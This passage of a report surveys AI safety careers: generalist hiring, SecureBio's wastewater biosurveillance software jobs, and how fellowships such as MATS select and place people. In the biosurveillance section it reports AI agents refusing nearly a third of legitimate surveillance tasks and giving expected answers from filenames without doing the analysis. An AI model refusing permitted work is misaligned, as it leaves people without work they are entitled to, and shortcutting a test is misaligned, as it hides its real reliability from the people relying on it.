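The small 2026 interview study of employers had less uniform findings. Its two researchers were trying to enter the field as generalists at their own expense, and acknowledged that this made them more likely to see a gap.

Nearly all the participants said they usually hired through personal connections, such as a recommendation from a departing colleague or a meeting at a conference. Open hiring rounds often brought few applications, or applicants who lacked the context the participants wanted. AI writing tools have made open rounds less useful, because anyone can now produce a fluent application in minutes. Managers can no longer treat a large number of applications as a sign of real interest, or a good letter as a sign of clear thinking, so they have more reason to rely on recommendations from people they know.

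Many of these managers find it hard to judge experience from outside the field because they have spent most of their careers inside it. They may not know what it takes to be promoted at a consultancy or a government department. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, replying to *New talent is coming to AI safety*, said several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. She had spent much of her career designing responses to new problems with too little information, which is close to what people in the field say it needs.

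The participants also disagreed about what to look for in candidates. Some put commitment to the mission first, because they thought people could pick up context later. Others thought anyone willing to accept the field's pay and uncertain prospects had already shown enough commitment, so they looked for professional skill instead. They agreed most about work tests, the main way of choosing operations staff. The participant who had done the most hiring considered nonprofit experience the best sign of a good candidate, because nonprofits have similar funding cycles and legal obligations.

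One participant, who ran a small, established research organisation, did not see a shortage. They had recently filled an operations job through a referral and did not count hiring among the organisation's main problems. Another participant, who matches candidates with employers, said that about half of the jobs they fill each year are related to operations. Both can be right, because an organisation that hires once every two years can rely on a single good contact, but a fast-growing organisation will soon run out of contacts.

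### If the shortage is real, why is it so hard to get in?

Marais, a web designer, had spent six months on volunteer projects and study without winning a paid contract. A communications professional who read her account objected that if demand were huge, nobody would need months of unpaid work to get a job. To this reader, the field sounded more like publishing, which is famous for having too many applicants. The reader argued that organisations should at least say they lack *highly skilled* generalists.

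The later interviews support part of this objection. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects job, and a hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready to advance. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of zero to five, although someone with a promising CV may not meet every requirement. Another organisation found that some candidates with impressive operational CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well by setting priorities and thinking independently.

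Employers' behaviour is also odd if they urgently need staff, because one would expect them to make decisions faster, raise pay or train people who nearly qualify. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Some organisations said they would rather leave a job empty than risk hiring the wrong person. Kairos did raise the pay range in its second advertisement, and the residency is a form of paid training, but 27 places are few compared with 670 applications for one job.

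Caution is understandable, however, because a bad operations manager in a team of six can miss a payroll, lose a grant report and take up weeks of the director's time. Ben West, who is trying to hire generalists, agreed to consider describing the need more precisely but explained why he found it difficult. The word "senior" puts off talented young people. Asking for people who "can do X" mostly tests applicants' confidence, and asking for people who have done X excludes those who could learn it. Referrals from people he trusts ensure quality, but he then never hires from outside his own circle.

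The evidence fits a shortage of people who have both proven skill and familiarity with the field, and a surplus of people who have only one. The claim that "AI safety needs generalists" is therefore misleading to a programmer who is thinking of leaving a job. It applies best to someone who has already run something, such as a team, a conference or a hiring process, and has followed the field for a while.

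### Whether an outsider can learn the context in weeks

The number of people who qualify for these jobs depends on how long it takes to learn enough about AI safety. Several employers interviewed thought that a competent senior professional could do this in weeks for most generalist jobs, while professional judgement and outside contacts take years to develop. One organisation had hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to build relationships with other institutions. That person learned enough within weeks and, by the employer's account, made the organisation much more effective.

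A reader with some experience of running an AI safety group thought newcomers would need a great deal of individual mentoring, which hardly anyone provides, and suspected that people who disagreed had low standards. Newcomers can memorise a short summary of each faction's views and think they understand the disagreement, a mistake he had made himself. He could accept hiring an accountant who would only ever do accounting, but an outsider hired for a narrow job may later be promoted to one that involves strategy, or move to another organisation that assumes they are ready for such work.

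On field-building, Zurek's view is closer to the sceptic's. She wrote that, apart from organisers in the effective altruism movement, there are almost no pools of candidates with field-building experience outside the AI safety community. When a reader questioned this, she explained that such people exist, but there is no obvious place to find them and their job titles make them hard to search for. Another reader disagreed, pointing out that environmental groups, labour movements and voter registration campaigns have decades of organising experience, and that their networks are often on LinkedIn. A recruiter could test this by contacting a few dozen union or campaign organisers.

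Kairos and Constellation want people to have context before they are hired for soft ops, but they also say that motivated junior people can learn quickly, and they built a three-month programme on that belief. If a recent graduate can learn enough in a summer, an experienced programme manager with the same introductions and mentoring should be able to as well. Most outsiders may simply lack the mentoring, in which case the field could get more senior staff by hiring them and then paying for a few months of it.

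Nobody has compared how insiders and outsiders perform in the same job, but the employers described problems that can arise when hiring puts context ahead of operations experience. At one organisation, people without an operations background had run operations as if it were research, which made corrections and extra training necessary. At another, which was six years old, a participant found no written record of how it had made its decisions and had to track down former staff to ask.

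## Software developers in biosecurity and small organisations

Bryan Sukidi's talent database at Kairos is a software project that does not involve training or testing AI models. Programmers can find other work of this kind in biosecurity and at small organisations that need websites, research tools and internal systems. One in five software engineering postings on the 80,000 Hours job board required neither research nor security skills. That is about 55 postings a year, some at large AI companies.

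Biosecurity means protecting people from dangerous organisms, including ones made or released deliberately. AI makes this more urgent because it could give more people expert help with engineering a pathogen. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, frontier models now score higher than every human expert tested, even in the expert's own area. SecureBio also runs a system that monitors wastewater and nasal swabs for new pathogens, and most current software jobs with published pay are on that system.

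### How wastewater becomes an alert

An ordinary PCR test looks for a pathogen chosen in advance. Metagenomic sequencing reads whatever genetic material is in a sample, so it can detect a virus that nobody was looking for. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes CASPER, a network in which the organisation and nine partner groups use this method on wastewater from American cities.

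Partners collect samples, usually every week, and laboratory staff extract the RNA and DNA. A sequencing machine reads short fragments from both ends, giving a "read pair" of about 300 genetic letters. A typical sample produces around a billion pairs. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,206 samples from 27 sites that together serve 13 million people, about 4% of the US population.

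The developers build the software that imports each file from the sequencing machine and attaches a record of where and when the sample was collected. Their main program, mgs-workflow, identifies what is in the sample and picks out the reads that come from viruses. If the data contain a known pathogen of concern, the system automatically raises an alert. Because mgs-workflow is open source, applicants can study its code before an interview.

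A separate program flags reads that show signs of genetic engineering. Another, called Outward Assembly, looks at the genetic context of each flagged read, which helps a reviewer decide what it came from. The system once flagged an engineered cytomegalovirus, which turned out to be a harmless product of vaccine development at one of the monitored sites. In an early test that Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Detecting genetically engineered viruses* describes, 35 billion read pairs produced 14 alerts. Reviewers could quickly dismiss 13 of them, and the other was a known engineered sequence derived from HIV. (The Nucleic Acid Observatory is the former name of SecureBio's detection team.)

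At that rate, the 50 billion read pairs the team now processes each week would produce about 20 alerts. The real number is probably higher, because SecureBio (2026) reports that by early 2026 reviewers were at risk of being overwhelmed by flagged reads.

Inefficient code also becomes a problem as datasets get larger. An algorithm that compares every item with every other does 100 times as much work when the data grow tenfold. Part of SecureBio's detection software was inefficient, but this did not matter while the program ran in seconds. As the data grew, the running time rose to hours, and developers had to rework the program to cut the time to a few minutes.

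The developers also added automatic tests for every code change and gave all output files a fixed format. These routine practices matter a lot here because if one program renames a column and the next can't find it, the system might report that a sample contains nothing dangerous without having checked it.

### How much the software can speed things up

In August 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio $17.2 million, mainly to cut the time from collecting a sample to having usable results from 14 days to three. The network's record in March was seven days, for a measles detection. If infections double every four days, they grow about elevenfold in 14 days but only 1.7-fold in three, so health officials who get results sooner have a much smaller outbreak to deal with.

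Software accounts for a small part of the delay. *SecureBio Detection is Hiring Software Engineers* (2026), a June post by the team's leader, sets a target of cutting data processing from about 12 hours to two. That would save ten of the 264 hours that SecureBio wants to remove, and most of the rest has to come from transport and laboratory work. But 12 hours would be a sixth of the total time in a three-day system, so the programming matters more as the other steps get faster. The developers also have to handle more data, since the grant is meant to raise the weekly average to 80 billion read pairs.

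Nobody yet knows how reliably the system would catch a dangerous pathogen. By March it had detected measles 21 times, including a single case among more than a million people, but SecureBio had not worked out how many cases it missed. The grant funds about a year of work and pays for sensitivity tests and for people to look for gaps in the system. SecureBio says protecting a whole country would take far more money, so the number of future jobs depends on whether governments or donors pay for expansion.

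SecureBio also evaluates OpenAI's models, so the grant creates an obvious conflict of interest. The organisation says that its evaluation team has separate leadership and budgets, and that the grant places no limits on what it publishes.

### How much biology a developer needs

The June post advertised two jobs that require no biology background. A year earlier, SecureBio's *Bioinformatics Engineer* posting preferred people who knew both software and bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer, but accepted people who were very strong in one and willing to learn the other. The engineer who joined the following winter had a degree in biological engineering and had built software pipelines at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. This suggests that applicants from other backgrounds compete with people who know both fields, though one hire is little evidence of how SecureBio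 treats those applicants.

Other biosecurity employers write software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders. It compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and flags matches for a person to review. IBBIS, an organisation in Geneva, maintains a free screening program called the Common Mechanism. Its *Senior Bioinformatics Engineer* (2025) role involved improving how the program finds and classifies matches, so applicants needed to know the standard tools for comparing sequences. SecureDNA, which also builds screening software, has asked developers for Rust programming skills, experience with secure software and familiarity with cryptography, and lists basic biology as nice to have.

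| Job | Pay | Background required |
|---|---|---|
| Bioinformatics Engineer, SecureBio (2025) | $110,000 to $150,000 | Two years' experience, with strong software or bioinformatics skills |
| Software Engineer, High-Performance Pipelines, SecureBio (2026) | $165,000 to $190,000 | Building and scaling data processing systems |
| Senior Cloud Infrastructure Engineer, SecureBio (2026) | $195,000 to $220,000 | Running large systems on Amazon's cloud |
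| Senior Bioinformatics Engineer, IBBIS (2025) | Not stated | Five years in bioinformatics or computational biology |

Developers who improve how biological sequences are compared need to know when a similarity is biologically meaningful, but those who make the comparison run on a thousand machines can mostly rely on colleagues for that. Programmers who want to learn some biology first can look at projects such as those IBBIS supervises for MATS fellows, one of which involves automating a map of DNA synthesis companies.

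SecureBio pays much less than METR, and both of the 2026 jobs are in person in Cambridge, Massachusetts. SecureBio did not sponsor visas for the 2025 job, and applicants went through interviews, a work trial at the office and reference checks. Its AI team is an alternative for people who can't move. In summer 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a remote job on that team for a senior software engineer to work on AI benchmarks.

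### What AI already does in biosurveillance

SecureBio now has frontier models review flagged reads first. Each model receives the reads, notes from the earlier analysis, written criteria and access to BLAST, a standard tool for finding similar sequences. The models handle the clear cases, which has cut the reviewers' workload by about 80%.

Models do much worse when they have to plan the analysis themselves. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 100 tasks based on real surveillance work, with raw or nearly raw sequencing data and no instructions on method. It covered 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, and the best two got about half of the tasks right. Agents usually chose suitable tools but used the wrong reference data, thresholds or adjustments.

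Agents scored lowest, at 20%, on detecting anomalies, where they often dismissed a rare but dangerous organism as background. They averaged 35% on recognising genetic engineering. A system for finding unknown threats needs these two abilities most. The study used models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which newer ones have since replaced, so current scores are probably higher.

SecureBio's results differ mostly because its staff had already solved much of the problem by deciding which reads deserved attention, what information to attach and what counted as a clear case. Designing such a system is a software job that includes planning for failure. Some combinations in the benchmark refused nearly a third of the tasks, presumably because questions about pathogens can look like requests for a weapon. A monitoring system needs to pass refused cases to a person instead of dropping them.

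Bhasin and colleagues also had to remove identifying details from their files, because an agent could sometimes name the organism from the filename alone and give the expected answer without doing any analysis. A developer testing an AI reviewer has to prevent the same shortcut, or the reviewer will look reliable until someone gives it an unlabelled sample.

### Product builders and Ought

Outside biosecurity, most of these jobs involve tools for researchers, funders or the public. In 2022 Ought, a nonprofit lab that built AI tools to help people reason, made the best-known argument for such work. It responded to Andy Jones's recent call for more engineers in AI safety by arguing that the field also needed "great product builders", including web developers, designers and product managers, to turn the ideas researchers now had about safer AI into working systems.

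Its main example was factored cognition, which means splitting a hard question into small steps that a person can check. To judge whether a drug prevents heart attacks, a system might find the trials, extract the number of patients in each, check how researchers chose the control group, and combine the results. If the answer is wrong, a user can look for the step that failed.

Ought had built a program called ICE to run and display such processes. A back-end developer had to record every step without making the system awkward for researchers to use. A front-end developer had to display a huge, irregular network of steps so that users could see its overall shape and open any part of it. Neither developer needed experience with machine learning.

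Ought also wanted a layer of software between its code and the many AI models it used, to record each task and its result. After collecting perhaps 1,000 or 100,000 examples, Ought could train a new model on them to replace the slow, expensive process. This was one way to carry out iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal for building more capable AI out of many simpler steps that people can supervise.

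Product managers had a harder choice between giving users of Elicit, Ought's research assistant, the short, quick answers they liked and showing how the system had reached an answer, which made it easier to trust. Ought thought that too many features meant to please users would slow its safety work, and that too much pure research would produce a method nobody used. Ought made this argument while recruiting, and it gave examples of useful work but no evidence that the work reduced any risk.

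In 2023 Elicit left Ought, the nonprofit that created it, and became a public benefit corporation that sells its tool to people who search and summarise scientific papers. This supports Ought's claim that product builders could make something people wanted, but it is much weaker evidence about safety, since a company can succeed by saving its customers time. Developers who join safety organisations that sell products, as Apollo Research now does, should ask how the employer chooses between features that customers want and features that make AI easier to supervise.

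### Whether coding agents leave room for these jobs

Coding agents have changed small organisations' need for developers more obviously than they have changed research engineering. A programme manager who has never programmed can now describe an application form or event page to an agent and have a working version the same day. Small AI safety, forecasting and field-building organisations seem to have published no figures on whether they hire fewer developers as a result.

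The best evidence from an employer comes from SecureBio, which listed skill with AI coding tools as a qualification for its 2025 job. In 2026 it was still looking for engineers, offering higher pay and a $5,000 bonus to anyone who referred a successful candidate. But its engineers handle enormous amounts of data, so we can infer little from its hiring about a six-person nonprofit that needs a website.

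The evidence on smaller employers is limited to job titles. In spring 2026 Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a "Data and Operations Specialist" at Constellation and a "Member of Technical Staff" at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Constellation's title suggests that it wanted someone to combine technical work with operations. That would be expected if AI agents now do much of the programming, but two titles are too few to establish a trend.

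A forecasting website shows what can go wrong when nobody on the staff understands the code. Such sites often use the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the result, where lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance scores 0.49 if it happens. Suppose this person keeps that forecast for 99 days and raises it to 95% on the last day. If the site saves only the latest forecast, the score is 0.0025, which is almost perfect. If it saves every forecast and averages the daily scores, the score is about 0.485. An agent can easily write either version, and both look fine in a demonstration. Somebody has to notice that the choice affects who appears to be a good forecaster, and that the site can't recover forecasts it has overwritten.

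Software mistakes matter more when personal data are involved. A fellowship's application system may hold thousands of CVs and references, and a staff member who builds one with an AI agent may not know how to check whether strangers can read the database.

Maintenance can also use up the time that agents save. If staff build 20 small tools and each needs three hours of maintenance a month, that takes 60 hours, more than a third of a full-time job. The work becomes harder when the person who made a tool leaves. An organisation in that position might need a developer again, or could share one with other organisations.

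AI agents have probably done the most harm to the job prospects of people who build simple websites. A web designer such as Marais now competes with employers' own staff. Developers have better prospects if they can take responsibility for a system that holds sensitive data or produces results other people rely on. At a small organisation, they will probably also have to do some of the operations or research work that the system supports.

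## How research fellowships select and place people

Programmers who would rather do research than maintain an organisation's systems often enter the field through a series of training programmes. A common order is a BlueDot Impact course, the ARENA bootcamp, a part-time SPAR project, a full-time MATS fellowship and then a job, though people can skip or reorder steps. Of the 26 people who finished ARENA in summer 2026, eight came from AI safety work or another fellowship.

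### From a free course to a paid fellowship

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course is free and takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. Participants read about topics such as interpretability, evaluations and ways of supervising very capable models, then discuss them online in groups of about eight. They learn what researchers in the field work on but finish with little to show an employer, so BlueDot offers a separate project sprint where they can produce something with an expert's help.

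ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches programming for alignment research. Participants work through exercises in pairs for four or five weeks in London. They build a small language model, train agents with reinforcement learning, write evaluations in Inspect and finish with a week-long project. ARENA pays no stipend but covers travel, housing and food. Applicants need good Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and they take a coding test before an interview. Anyone can study the exercises online.

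SPAR gives people their first supervised research experience. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, participants work remotely on a professional's project for 5 to 20 hours a week over three months. SPAR has not paid stipends, but most participants could keep a job during the program.

MATS fellows do full-time research with a mentor for 12 weeks. For the winter 2027 programme, MATS offers $6,400 a month plus housing, meals, travel and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. Fellows can then apply to continue for 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of those who apply succeed. MATS recommends SPAR to applicants for research experience and ARENA for technical skills.

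The Anthropic Fellows Program is an alternative to MATS that pays more. In *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, Rumage (2026) puts the total stipend at a little over $65,000 for four months. Fellows also get about $15,000 a month for computing. The programme began with safety research but now has five tracks, including machine learning systems and reinforcement learning, so applicants should check what each track is for. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows, whereas MATS helps with J-1 visas.

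| Programme | Time | Pay | Share of applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot technical course | 30 hours | None | No figure |
| ARENA | 4 to 5 weeks, full-time | None, but living costs covered | 5% to 6% (summer 2026) |
| SPAR | 3 months, part-time | None | 13% to 33% (autumn 2025) |
| MATS | 12 weeks, full-time | $6,400 a month plus housing and meals | 5.7% (summer 2026) |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months, full-time | $3,850 a week | No figure |

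ARENA's rate is a range because its summer report gives the number of offers as 30 in one part and 35 in another, out of 571 applications. SPAR's rate depends on how many projects a person applies to. Its *Advice for applying* gives 13% for one or two projects, 20% for three to five and 33% for six to ten.

Applying to more SPAR projects raises the chance of getting in, but by less than it would if every application had the same independent chance. People who sent one or two applications got in 13% of the time. If the chances were independent, that would mean about 9% per application and about 52% for someone who sent eight. The actual rate for eight was 33%, probably because whatever puts off one mentor tends to put off others. Choosing a less popular project may help more, since one project received 249 applications and another received five.

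The unpaid steps are hardest for people who have to leave a job to take them. BlueDot Impact offers them career transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000. Someone with a steady income can also do the BlueDot course and a SPAR project in the evenings and apply to MATS without attending ARENA.

### How MATS went from 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

The most detailed account of how a fellowship chooses people is a set of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026, which MATS (2026) appears to have produced to plan its autumn intake. The analyses have no named author and are on a website separate from MATS's own, but they use test scores and mentors' ratings that an outsider would be unlikely to have. They are also broadly consistent with MATS's public pages, which describe similar stages and an acceptance rate of about 4% to 7%. MATS's public advice doesn't mention the more surprising findings, so the unsigned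 analyses are the only source for them.

MATS first reviewed applications centrally for its summer 2026 intake. Before that, each group of mentors reviewed its own applicants, though the previous intake also had some central review. The numbers below come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
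| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached mentors | 804 | 40% |
| Got further attention from a mentor, such as a work test | 519 | 65% |
| Appeared on a mentor's ranked list | 189 | 36% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 67% |

MATS first used a language model to reject applicants who clearly fell short. It also used a language model to score the remaining applications against written criteria, and used the scores to decide who advanced. Mentors then reviewed the people who had applied to work with them, and 63 people on the mentors' lists went onto a waiting list.

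The analyses give different numbers for how many people reached mentors. The summary gives about 600, which may cover only the empirical track, for people who do experiments on AI models. The detailed count has 638 empirical applicants at this stage, but another page has 791. The number of offers is more consistent.

Of the 1,683 people who chose the empirical track, 107 (6.4%) received an offer. The computing infrastructure track, which seems to suit systems programmers, had 277 applicants, of whom only 6 (2.2%) received an offer. Applicants could choose several tracks and are counted in each, so these percentages are only a rough guide to the odds of an offer in any one track.

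MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about a quarter of the applicants had applied before. They did better than first-timers, mainly because more of them got through the early stages. Some had probably improved, but people who came close the first time are also more likely to try again.

### What the score rewards

For the empirical track, MATS combined five ratings into one score:

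Score = 0.50 × research × relevance + 0.35 × technical + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical = 0.50 × machine learning + 0.30 × software + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance is 1.0 if the applicant's research experience is directly related to the projects they applied for, 0.85 if it is in a neighbouring area and 0.60 if it is distant.

If each rating ran from 0 to 10 (the real score runs from 0 to 4), one more point for software would add 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.105 to the score. One more point for directly relevant research would add 0.5, nearly five times as much.

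An experienced engineer might rate 9 for software, 6 for machine learning, 6 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills, with research that rates 4 but is in a distant area. This gives a technical rating of 6.9 and a total score of about 4.7. Raising software to a perfect 10 would add only 0.105, while doing research of the same quality on a directly relevant topic would add 0.8. A few months on a SPAR project would therefore help this applicant much more than further software practice.

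MATS chose the weights by judgement. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* compares them with the weights that best predict which applicants mentors ranked. Those were 0.57 for research, 0.23 for mathematics, 0.15 for software, 0.05 for soft skills and zero for machine learning. Mentors surely see some use in machine learning, but its effect is hard to isolate because people who are good at it are often good at software and mathematics too, and only 65 of the 480 people in the comparison had been ranked. The new weights predicted rankings only slightly better than the old ones.

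The analyses use the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well a score predicts a decision. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person whom mentors ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen person they didn't rank. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect predictor would give 1.

MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* found that the score predicted mentors' rankings with an AUC of 0.82 among all empirical applicants, but only 0.68 among those who reached mentors. The first figure is inflated because MATS had used the score to reject people, and mentors couldn't rank applicants whose applications they never saw. The second is a fairer test of whether mentors agree with the score, and it shows only moderate agreement.

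### The coding test that did not predict performance

In the three intakes before summer 2026, applicants took a commercial coding test from CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their results with whether they were admitted and with how mentors later rated those who took part. Mentors rated fellows on subject skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission.

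| Intake | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| Eighth | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| Ninth | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

A correlation of +1 would mean that the test ranked fellows exactly as their mentors did, and zero would mean that the two rankings were unrelated. All three correlations are close to zero. The AUCs are less impressive than they look because MATS chose people partly on the test result.

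It would be easy to conclude that the test is useless, but MATS has ratings only for people it admitted. Selection reduces the differences between people's test scores, and this lowers the correlation. If r is the correlation among all applicants and u is the spread of scores among those admitted divided by the spread among all applicants, then, in the simplest case of selection on the test alone, the correlation among those admitted is:

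r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose the correlation among all applicants is 0.4, which would make the test quite useful, and a programme admits only the top 10% of scorers. Among those admitted, the spread of scores shrinks to about 0.41 of its original size, and the correlation falls to about 0.18. With 70 fellows, the margin of error is about 0.24 either way, so data from a single intake could easily show no clear correlation.

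This is probably not the full explanation. The average over all 198 fellows is about −0.09, with a margin of roughly 0.14, so even 0.18 looks too high. But MATS did not select on the test alone. Someone with a mediocre coding score usually got in because something else was impressive, such as a published paper. If that person and a brilliant programmer do equally well, the test appears to predict nothing among fellows, even though it might still identify applicants who would struggle.

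The evidence therefore supports giving the test little weight when choosing between strong applicants, but it does not show that MATS could safely admit people who fail it. The analysis recommended dropping the test or relying on it less, but MATS still gives a three-to-five-hour coding assessment to empirical applicants who advance far enough in the winter 2027 round. MATS had switched to a custom test by summer 2026, and nobody yet knows whether it predicts performance better.

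A test from outside MATS gave a similar result. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a group of MATS projects whose applicants take a five-hour research engineering work test at home. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that 87 people's results had a correlation of only 0.05 with MATS's own score and 0.15 with the coding test. Both correlations could be due to chance, and the 87 had already passed several rounds of selection. Only six of them received offers through these projects, and they averaged 32 points on the work test, compared with 22 for most of those rejected. For these projects at least, doing well on the work test seems to matter more than a slightly better application.

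Predicting performance from applications is difficult. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that the available application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three intakes. The rest may depend on the project, how well the fellow and mentor get on, and luck. The ratings are also imperfect, because a mentor who likes a fellow's work tends to give high marks for everything. A rejection is weak evidence that someone would be bad at research, and MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times.

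### What mentors look for

Mentors make the final choice, and they want evidence of research ability. For summer 2026, MATS offered a test of research taste in which applicants evaluated a fictional research project about nanobots. Mentors ranked 47% of applicants who exceeded expectations on the test and 12% of those who fell below them, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI tools on the test. They scored about as high as the best group, but mentors ranked only three of them.

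References matter too. Applicants could name up to two referees, and those with a reference from an AI safety organisation had the best chance of being ranked. SPAR can also help with references, because its mentors see how someone works over three months.

Some people in the field think these methods select the wrong people. In the forum exchange *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a critic who recruits for the nonprofit Lightcone argued that the typical fellow had become worse over several intakes. He said half the fellows finished the programme unable to explain why AI might be an existential risk. He thought that applicants got better at looking suitable as places became more prestigious, and that MATS was shifting to meet the needs of companies hiring machine learning researchers.

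Someone who helps run MATS disagreed. He said that fellows' coding scores, mentors' ratings and job placements had all improved, while the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. He agreed that more mentors now cared mainly about research execution, but thought this was good.

The acceptance rate can't settle this dispute, because it falls whenever applications grow faster than places, whether or not the programme is choosing well. The unsigned analyses also give less support to the claim of steady improvement, since the average mentor rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four intakes. But different mentors gave those ratings, and they may have become stricter as fellows improved.

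A third person in the exchange, who mentors fellows, said that most of the projects he saw at a recent poster session seemed shallow. He thought fellows had good reason to choose such projects, because three months is a short time for deep research and a fellow who needs a job benefits more from a finished paper than from thinking carefully about a hard question. In its own analysis, MATS recommends paying attention to applicants' publications, which strengthens this incentive before the fellowship begins.

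### What happens to fellows afterwards

Before its summer 2026 programme, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. When it advertised the winter programme, it reported 75% for those who had graduated before 2026. The second figure also covers people who graduated in 2025, so the drop does not show that earlier alumni left the field. Recent graduates have had less time to find jobs and face more competition.

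MATS does not explain in these announcements how it traced its alumni, what counts as working in the field, or whether the figure includes people still on its own paid extension. Someone who finished the main programme in late 2025 could have been on the extension for most of 2026.

A survey in the third quarter of 2025 provides more detail but has a clear bias. Only 123 alumni answered, compared with the 446 fellows MATS counted a few months later, and MATS describes the respondents as skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. If 90% of respondents had jobs in the field but only 60% of the other fellows did, the overall figure would be about 68%. The survey's table of employers is also hard to believe, because it lists 94% of respondents in one group as working at AI safety organisations and 100% as working at frontier AI companies.

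LASR Labs, a full-time research programme in London, says 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. BlueDot says a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. It also says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and that hundreds of them now work on making AI go well. A quarter of 10,000 would be 2,500, so BlueDot is probably counting only some of its students as graduates, or counting jobs outside the field as impactful roles.

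Anthropic has published different figures for how many of its fellows receive offers or join the company. In the posting for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic said that over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, a copy of an announcement on another website, says instead that over 40% of the first cohort joined the company. Rumage said that 25% to 50% of fellows received offers, depending on the cohort. Most recently, Anthropic said that over 35% of past fellows had joined full-time to work on safety.

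These figures can all be correct, because some people turn down offers and some cohorts do better than others. The newest figure is the most useful because it covers a much larger programme. Anthropic planned the first cohort for 10 to 15 people, and 40% of that would be four to six. More than 200 people have now taken part, and 35% of 200 would be 70, although the calculation may exclude people still on the programme. These are good odds for someone on the programme who wants to work at Anthropic, but the company has not said how many people apply.

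### Whether the fellowship makes the difference

A programme that accepts one applicant in 20 could report excellent results even if it taught nothing, because many of the people it chose would have found jobs anyway. For example, according to ARENA's summer 2026 report, six of the 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs lined up at the end, but all six had accepted or received their offers before the course started. Another six were being considered for jobs. ARENA counts two of those as cases where it made a difference, because the hiring process began as a result of the participant being at ARENA or its shared office.

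MATS could measure its effect by following the 63 people on its waiting list, whom mentors had also ranked. Suppose that after two years 75% of fellows and 55% of people who stayed on the waiting list work in the field. If the fellows were stronger to begin with, that would explain at least some of the 20-point gap. The fellowship's effect could also be larger than the gap, because some people on the waiting list would have joined other fellowships. Comparing applicants just above and below the score cut-off would work less well, since mentors hardly ever ranked anyone near it. None of the outcome figures above includes either kind of comparison.

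The best available evidence concerns how fellowships might help. In a survey of MATS alumni, 32 people said the program had improved their research or technical skills. Thirty mentioned a stronger CV, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. People could choose more than one answer, but together the last three came up more than twice as often as skills. A better CV or reference can help a fellow get hired without making them better at the job, so it benefits the fellow but not necessarily the field.

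References may be so valuable because employers have few people who can supervise beginners. According to the forum discussion *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, the dominant signal in hiring is having worked directly with someone whose judgement employers trust. A fellowship lets newcomers get that experience without already having a job.

Some alumni describe this route in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Johannes Treutlein says that MATS matched him with Evan Hubinger, whose projects would otherwise have been harder to join. He now works on testing alignment at Anthropic, where Hubinger leads a team. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi had no academic background, and after MATS he worked as a contractor for METR, testing GPT-4 before its release. MATS chose these stories for its website, so they show that a fellowship can lead to jobs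 like these but not how often it does.

Fellowships also seem to speed up learning. ARENA's participants estimated that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn on their own what the course teaches in four weeks. They were guessing, and the time saved varied by subject, from more than two weeks for reinforcement learning to a few days for evaluations. One participant thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

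A fellowship probably helps a capable programmer with no research contacts much more than it helps someone who already has an offer from a safety team. The field may still benefit less than the fellow does, because if an employer has only one supervised position, a fellow who gets it may just replace another good applicant.

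## How people get hired without a research fellowship

In late 2025 Emily Marais, a freelance web designer and developer, watched a video about the *AI 2027* scenario and decided to look for work in AI safety. By her account in June 2026, advisers told her in two career calls that the field needed her skills, but she rarely saw jobs for them on job boards. She then volunteered for AISafety.com, which lists events and training programmes, researching what users needed and redesigning the events page. She also volunteered for IAIGA, rebuilding its website with Claude Code and setting up a database for signatures. She took a short BlueDot course and went to an effective altruism conference in London, while doing commercial work to pay her bills. After six months she had promising leads but no paid contract.

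Marais (2026) wrote in *Plugging the generalist gap in AI safety with freelancers* that her first paid offer was already in her inbox when she checked her email straight after posting that account nine days earlier. The account can't have led to the offer, so her volunteering or the conference probably did. People at the conference had told her what work they needed and suggested trying a small project together. She thought she would still have had no offer if she had wanted a full-time job, because an organisation loses little if a few days of freelance work turn out badly.

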